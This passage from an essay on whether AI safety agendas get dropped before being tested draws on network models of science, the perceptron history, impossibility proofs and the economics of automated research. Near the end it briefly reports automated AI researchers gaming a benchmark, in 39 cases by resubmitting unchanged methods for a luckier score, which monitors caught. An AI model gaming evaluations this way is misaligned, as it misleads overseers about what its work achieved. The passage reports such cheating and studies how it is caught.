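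Palmer's study was large and careful, but he could easily have missed the bacteria. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach in 1979. He and Barry Marshall had trouble persuading their colleagues, so Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. They received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

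Zollman doesn't blame the individual scientists, who reasonably trusted a strong study over weaker reports. He suggests that things might have gone better if fewer people had read the study or if more of them had been stubborn, but that if both had been true, doctors might still disagree about ulcers today.

### How far the models hold

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times, to compare the cycle with the complete network. In groups of ten, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time instead of 50.1%, and it vanished at 52.5%. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.1% of runs and the cycle in all of them. The complete network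 settled in 20 rounds on average and the cycle in 1,977.

Poor communication helps only when the problem is hard, which in these models means few scientists, small batches of data and options that are difficult to tell apart. Small AI safety agendas meet the first two conditions. Nobody knows whether they meet the third, because finding out how the agendas compare would require results.

Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that researchers keep investigating both options, or that there be a standard for how much evidence people need before they dismiss a theory. They don't recommend that scientists hide data from each other, particularly when data are scarce. In all the models they discuss, they found support for Zollman's conclusion that the community needs a period of diverse beliefs. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise treat reduced communication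 as one of several ways to avoid settling too early, and warn that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity matters mainly for difficult problems. He lists experiments in which groups searching among many possible solutions sometimes do better when their members know less about each other's attempts. But he also cites models by Borg and colleagues in which the value of communication depends on whether scientists share criticism of their own positions. He writes that many of the predictions about whole communities remain untested. The models therefore show how a community can lose a good option, but give little idea of how often this happens.

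Zollman also describes exploration as a public good. In the two-agenda example, a researcher who tries the new agenda again after its first failure expects a sixth of a success less than one who stays on the established agenda, but everyone sees the result. Researchers who look after their own careers will therefore explore too little, even if they all agree that someone should explore.

A newer model makes it easier to see which assumption causes the problem. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated researchers who hold two theories of burning at once. One theory is that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so what remains should weigh less, and the other is that burning takes up oxygen, so what remains should weigh more. The simulated researchers first saw evidence for phlogiston. When the evidence changed,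 they were uncertain for a while and then switched to oxygen.

They could recover because observations arrived in every round, whichever theory they favoured. In Zollman's model, by contrast, a scientist learns about a method only if somebody uses it. Zollman's model mostly fits abandoned agendas. Ordinary work on language models may reveal facts relevant to a theory of agents, for instance, but it is unlikely to produce the theorems that the theory lacks.

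After DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders, enough researchers kept studying the method that some of them found a partial explanation for its failures at steering. An agenda with three researchers may have nobody left to check a discouraging result.

### The perceptron

The best-known case in AI concerns neural networks. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns. The simplest version multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Whenever it misclassifies a pattern, a simple rule changes the weights.

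In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved limits on what a network with one layer of adjustable weights can do. The most famous limit concerns "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, the network would have to satisfy four conditions:

- neither input on: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on: w₁ > t
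- only the second on: w₂ > t
- both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The second and third conditions together give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t can't be negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No suitable weights exist, so no amount of training will help.

Minsky and Papert also proved much more general results. Rosenblatt's machines passed the image through fixed feature detectors before the adjustable weights. Such a machine can determine whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even only if at least one detector takes input from every point. Detectors that each take input from a limited number of points are also not enough to determine whether a figure is in one piece once the image is large. These proofs refuted the claim that such a machine could learn any classification people might want.

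Minsky and Papert didn't refute the same claim about networks with more layers. Adding a layer is enough to solve "exclusive or". One unit in the middle detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Researchers lacked a good way to train the middle units, because it wasn't clear which of them had caused a mistake. Minsky and Papert suspected that the extension to more layers would prove "sterile", but they presented this as an intuitive judgement and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. By the definitions this report uses for AI safety agendas, the claim about multilayer networks was untested.

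Many people nevertheless took the book to have settled the matter. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people came to draw a much broader conclusion from the book's proofs and arguments, that neural networks could make no further progress and had to be abandoned. Olazaran attributes this "official" interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which computers manipulate symbols by explicit rules. As symbolic AI became established, its leaders gained authority and influence over who received resources, and the official interpretation helped justify their position. Olazaran finds that researchers in the area had considerable room to interpret the results differently.

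Symbolic AI also had more funding. The US Office of Naval Research had supported Rosenblatt. Kube-Dojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a teaching page on the history of AI, reports that Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff, one of that office's directors, on how much more ARPA (later DARPA) spent on symbolic AI. If the gap was large, symbolic AI could have outgrown neural networks even without Minsky and Papert's book.

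That is one reason to doubt the popular story that a single book killed a field. Another historical account treats the book as only one factor in the decline. Rosenblatt died in 1971, so neural networks lost their best-known advocate soon after the book came out. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert complains that the standard history gives him a role in a "romantic story" that resembles a fairy tale. He admits that he isn't a neutral observer, but his account and Olazaran's both suggest that the proofs alone contributed less to the decline than people later remembered.

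In the 1980s researchers found a practical way to train the middle layers. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changed the output. They could then measure the error at the output and work backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight had contributed to it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made this method, called back-propagation, widely known in 1986. Paul Werbos had described a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis, when few people were looking for such a method.

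Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems still hold, but the extrapolation to multilayer networks turned out to be false. Olazaran writes that people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

Better funding in 1969 would not necessarily have produced modern AI twenty years early. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on LessWrong, argues that neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon, because they use many parallel connections, whereas early computers saved money by reusing a few small circuits. If so, it would have been fair at the time to call neural networks too slow, though it was still wrong to call them refuted.

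### Programmes without a sequel

Neural networks and the ulcer bacterium are famous because they turned out to matter, which makes them a poor sample of dropped research. Suppose scientists drop 100 programmes, five of which would have worked, and someone later revives two of those five. The two revivals become well known, but hardly anyone writes about the 95 programmes that deserved to end, so a reader of popular history could think that dropped ideas are usually right. The other three good programmes also go unnoticed, because nobody went back to them. The famous cases therefore show that experts can wrongly abandon a good idea, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

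The comparison with AI safety is also weak because the other ideas could be tested directly. Once researchers had back-propagation and faster computers, they could train a multilayer network and check whether it classified patterns correctly. Marshall could take antibiotics and get better. A revival of agent foundations would probably begin with definitions and theorems, and it could make progress for years without settling the original critics' question.

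A better estimate would need a list of programmes, each added when people dropped it and before anyone knew how it would turn out. For AI safety, the list could start with the Arb team's "Graveyard" entries. Most of them would need a second attempt before they could inform the estimate, since an agenda that nobody has worked on again has no outcome to record.

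## When dropping an untested agenda is reasonable

AI safety researchers have to give up some ideas without testing them. If a fair test of each of the roughly 70 agendas in the Arb survey took 20 researcher-years (an invented figure), 100 people would need 14 years to test them all. By then others would have written many more proposals, because a proposal takes only weeks to write. If every proposal deserved a test, the people who wrote the most proposals would decide what everyone else worked on.

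This is a good reason to leave most agendas untested, but it justifies only giving them low priority, since it would apply even if all 70 were sound. A shortage of time also justifies only low priority. If MIRI was right that a theory of agents will come too late, funders should prefer something quicker even if the theory is correct.

Critics can also point out that most new ideas fail, which lowers the probability that any particular one works. Even experts' ideas often fail at first. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI systems with people at training bad behaviour, such as deception, out of language models. The 30 human ideas came from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop each method. For three of the seven kinds of bad behaviour covered, no human idea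 improved the model on every safety benchmark without significantly damaging its general abilities.

Those were first attempts, and the researchers couldn't revise them after seeing a result. An agenda gets many attempts, so it has a better chance than a single idea. Still, a critic who knows little about a new agenda can reasonably start from a low estimate, such as a 5% chance that it works. That estimate supports calling the agenda "unpromising", but to call it "refuted" without an experiment, the critic needs a sound argument against the agenda itself.

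### When an argument is enough

Minsky and Papert showed by argument alone that a one-layer perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", so nobody had to train one to find out. Their argument was enough because it relied only on the machine's precise definition and covered every possible setting of the weights. Similarly, an argument against a safety agenda must contradict something the agenda needs, use premises that the agenda's defenders accept or that someone has established independently, and cover every version of the claim that the defenders still want to pursue.

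Großmann cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that meets these conditions for one ambitious claim. They showed in 2021 that no program can always decide whether an AI's action will cause harm, if the AI is able to run any computation. The core of the argument is short:

1. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly.
2. Take any harmless computation, and write a program that runs it and then does something harmful if the computation ever finishes.
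3. The checker can now determine whether the computation finishes, because the program causes harm only in that case.
4. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every computation, so the checker can't exist.

This refutes any agenda that depends on a checker giving a correct yes or no for every action, but not the British programme's plan for a gatekeeper, which can block the hard cases. The gatekeeper will also block some safe plans as a result, and if it blocks too many, nobody will want to use it.

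Many impossibility arguments rule out only one version of an agenda. For example, Großmann cites Eckersley, who used results about combining many people's preferences to show that no single objective can satisfy all reasonable requirements. This counts against trying to find the one correct objective for AI. Gabriel and Keeling accept that people's values differ, and propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible but objects that someone has to define a fair process. He may be right, but his objection concerns a new claim, which Eckersley's proof doesn't settle.

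Other arguments set a standard that hardly anything could meet. Großmann also reports a proof by Agarwal that no finite set of observations can generally certify that a system will behave as required on an unlimited range of inputs. Engineers can't test a bridge under every possible load either, but they build bridges that stand. Unlike a bridge, a superintelligent AI might look for the cases nobody tested. That's a serious worry, but it's an additional premise that isn't part of the proof.

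An argument can also assume what the two sides disagree about. A critic might start from the premise that no system can predict well without pursuing goals, and conclude that Scientist AI is impossible. The conclusion follows, but LawZero denies the premise, so the critic needs separate evidence for it.

Often some evidence supports each premise, but not enough to settle it. Suppose a method can't work if two premises are both true, and each has an independent 80% chance of being true. The argument then has a 64% chance of ruling the method out. If the method would otherwise have a 20% chance of working, it now has a 7.2% chance. A funder could reasonably drop it on that basis, though the argument has only shown that the method is less likely to work.

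A sound impossibility proof can also help the researchers whose plan it rules out, because it shows exactly which requirements can't all be met together, and they can then choose which requirement to relax. UK AISI, which funds alignment research, counts impossibility results among the tools for restating alignment problems in more tractable terms.

### What a test is worth

Without a refutation, a funder has to decide whether a test is worth its cost. Suppose an agenda has a 5% chance of working. A test would reveal a working method half the time and would never make a hopeless one look good. Without the test, nobody will pursue the agenda. The chance that the test leads to a success is

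0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

If a success is worth V, after subtracting the cost of developing the method, and the test costs c, then the test pays on average when

0.025 × V > c, or V > 40c

A $1 million test therefore pays if success is worth more than $40 million. Other assumptions give very different thresholds:

| Chance that the agenda works | Chance that the test reveals a working method | Success must be worth more than |
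|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10 times the cost |
| 5% | 50% | 40 times the cost |
| 5% | 10% | 200 times the cost |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 times the cost |

The quality of the test matters as much as the quality of the agenda. "Someone should test it" is a weak reply to a critic if nobody can describe a test with a decent chance of finding a method that works. Nobody can describe such a test for agent foundations, whereas LawZero has at least described several experiments.

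Agendas that aim to prevent a catastrophe pass this calculation too easily. If success is worth $100 billion, a $1 million test of the same quality is worth funding even when the agenda has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of working. Almost every agenda in the Arb survey would pass, so a funder with a limited budget can't use the calculation to choose among them.

The funder also has to compare the test with the best other use of the money. If success is worth $100 million, the $1 million test returns $2.5 million on average. If $1 million spent on established work would return $4 million, the funder should skip the test even though it would pay for itself. The test is the better choice only if success is worth more than $160 million. If there is also a 50% chance that the method will come too late to use, that threshold doubles to $320 million.

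Real tests also produce false successes, as research on sparse autoencoders did repeatedly. If a test wrongly approves 5% of hopeless methods, about two-thirds of the methods it approves will be hopeless, and the funder will waste money developing them. If development costs ten times as much as the test, then for the test to be worth running, the value of a success before subtracting development costs must be 69 times the cost of the test, compared with 50 times for a test without false successes.

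If the error-free test finds nothing, the chance that the agenda works falls from 5% to about 2.6%. The funder can reasonably stop there, even though the test hasn't refuted the agenda.

### Treating the lack of a test as support

Defenders of an agenda make the opposite mistake when they count the lack of a refutation in its favour. Without a test, there is no result to update on. An agenda with a 5% chance of working in 2016 still has a 5% chance ten years later if nothing relevant has happened since.

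Answering a critic doesn't raise an agenda's probability of success above what it was before the criticism. Suppose an impossibility argument lowers someone's estimate from 5% to 1%, and a defender then shows that the argument applies only to a version of the agenda nobody was pursuing. The estimate should go back to 5% and no higher, because the defender has only removed a reason for doubt.

The starting probability may also be lower than it seems, because several things must all be true for an agenda to help. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that the danger is real, a 15% chance that the method would reduce it if so, and a 30% chance that the team could then finish in time. Multiplying these gives the agenda a 2.7% chance of helping.

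Defenders can also make a claim impossible to test by defining its terms loosely. Großmann warns that if people call an AI misaligned whenever it causes harm, they can explain any failure as misalignment. "Aligned AI won't cause harm" would then be true by definition, and no accident could count against it. He recommends specifying the intended behaviour beforehand, and compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

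### Automated research and the cost of a test

Automated research could make many tests cheaper. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's language models. Each one reads the literature, proposes a training method, uses it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and receives a score on three to five safety benchmarks. It keeps trying for up to 48 hours. Five work in parallel on the same kind of bad behaviour and can see each other's results.

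Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%. For all ten kinds of bad behaviour in the study, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid people $150 an hour.

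Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had one attempt, whereas the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score. The $4 covers only the use of the language model, but the price difference is large enough to matter even if the true cost is several times higher.

Suppose AI can do the work that accounts for 80% of the $1 million test's cost, at that price difference. The test would then cost about $221,000, and under the original assumptions success would have to be worth only about $8.9 million, instead of $40 million, to justify the test. Some agendas that funders reasonably left untested would now be worth testing. About 90% of the remaining cost would be for work that AI can't do, such as deciding what to measure.

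Automation also lowers the cost of competing work, possibly by more than it lowers the cost of the test. Suppose established work on measurable problems used to return $2 per dollar, and the test $2.50. If automation cuts the entire cost of the established work by a factor of 37.5, but only part of the test's cost by that factor, the established work returns $75 per dollar and the test about $11. The test is then the worse buy, even though it costs less than before. Returns on the established work will fall as the easy improvements run out, but for a while automation could strengthen the case for leaving a neglected agenda untested.

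The study by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to expect this. They chose problems that already had public benchmarks and left out tasks that are hard to supervise, including eliciting latent knowledge, one of the main difficulties for Scientist AI. They write that without benchmarks, the automated researchers "have nothing to hill-climb against". They gave the later version of the paper a more modest title, which refers only to mitigating "well-characterized" failures.

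The automated researchers also mostly followed the dominant literature. For sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers. For power seeking, 95% used one family of methods. Researchers like these might make few attempts at an agenda with only a few papers unless someone asks them to. When the team accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel, they did as well or better on the scores they were optimising. In a separate audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

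On tasks without a reliable score, a quick test may give the wrong answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice, leaving everyone confident in a method that doesn't work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a report on three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, gives some early support. Each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled batches of proposed changes, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The scores also often failed to measure what mattered in the task.

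Automated researchers also sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Their monitors could catch this partly because the rules were explicit, and it is harder to write explicit rules for judging whether a new definition of "agent" is any good.

### Does it reach neglected theory?

Theorists can get more help from AI than these benchmark experiments suggest. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 groups of results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. If the failed attempts took just as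 long, each group of results took about 32 hours of computing, which is still very little for problems that mathematicians had left open.

In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single AI agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. His warning is about how the model found the proofs. People can check the proofs without access to the model, and have begun to.

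If other researchers get similar tools, a theoretical agenda with a precisely stated conjecture could receive years' worth of attempts in a week. A proof would settle the mathematical part of the claim, and a disproof would refute it with much less work than before. If the model is good at problems of that kind, even its failure to find either would be better evidence than a lack of results from three part-time theorists.

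Checking proofs is slower than generating them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who found one paper so hard to follow that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

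The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they think it means. This matters especially for refutations, because a flawless disproof refutes a theory of agents only if its formal definition of "agent" is the one the researchers had in mind. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system designed to keep an informal claim, its formal version and the proof consistent.

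So far, AI has done much better at solving stated problems than at choosing them. The creators of First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, say that most modern research consists of working out what the question is, as reported in Anthropic (2026). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The test covered only two cases and predates OpenAI's October release. After that release, Zvi (2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that he still thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, though he expects this to change before long.

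Logical induction is an example of where help from current models might stop. Garrabrant and colleagues had to find their condition about traders before they could prove anything about it. Given the condition, a current model might find the proofs in an afternoon. It's much less clear that the model would have thought of the condition, or that anyone would have recognised it as the right one among many alternatives.

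Automation may eventually help people judge such work too. Carlsmith suggests using automated researchers to test and improve methods for evaluating other research, including ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves. If those methods become reliable, people could use them to evaluate definitions and arguments. Until then, automated researchers can't evaluate a neglected theory this way.

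LawZero is better placed to benefit from automated researchers soon, because Bengio's team has already described experiments they could help run. A funder who passed over an agenda because testing it was too expensive should check the price again every year or so, but one who dropped an agenda because of a sound proof against it has no such reason to look again unless its researchers change the claim.
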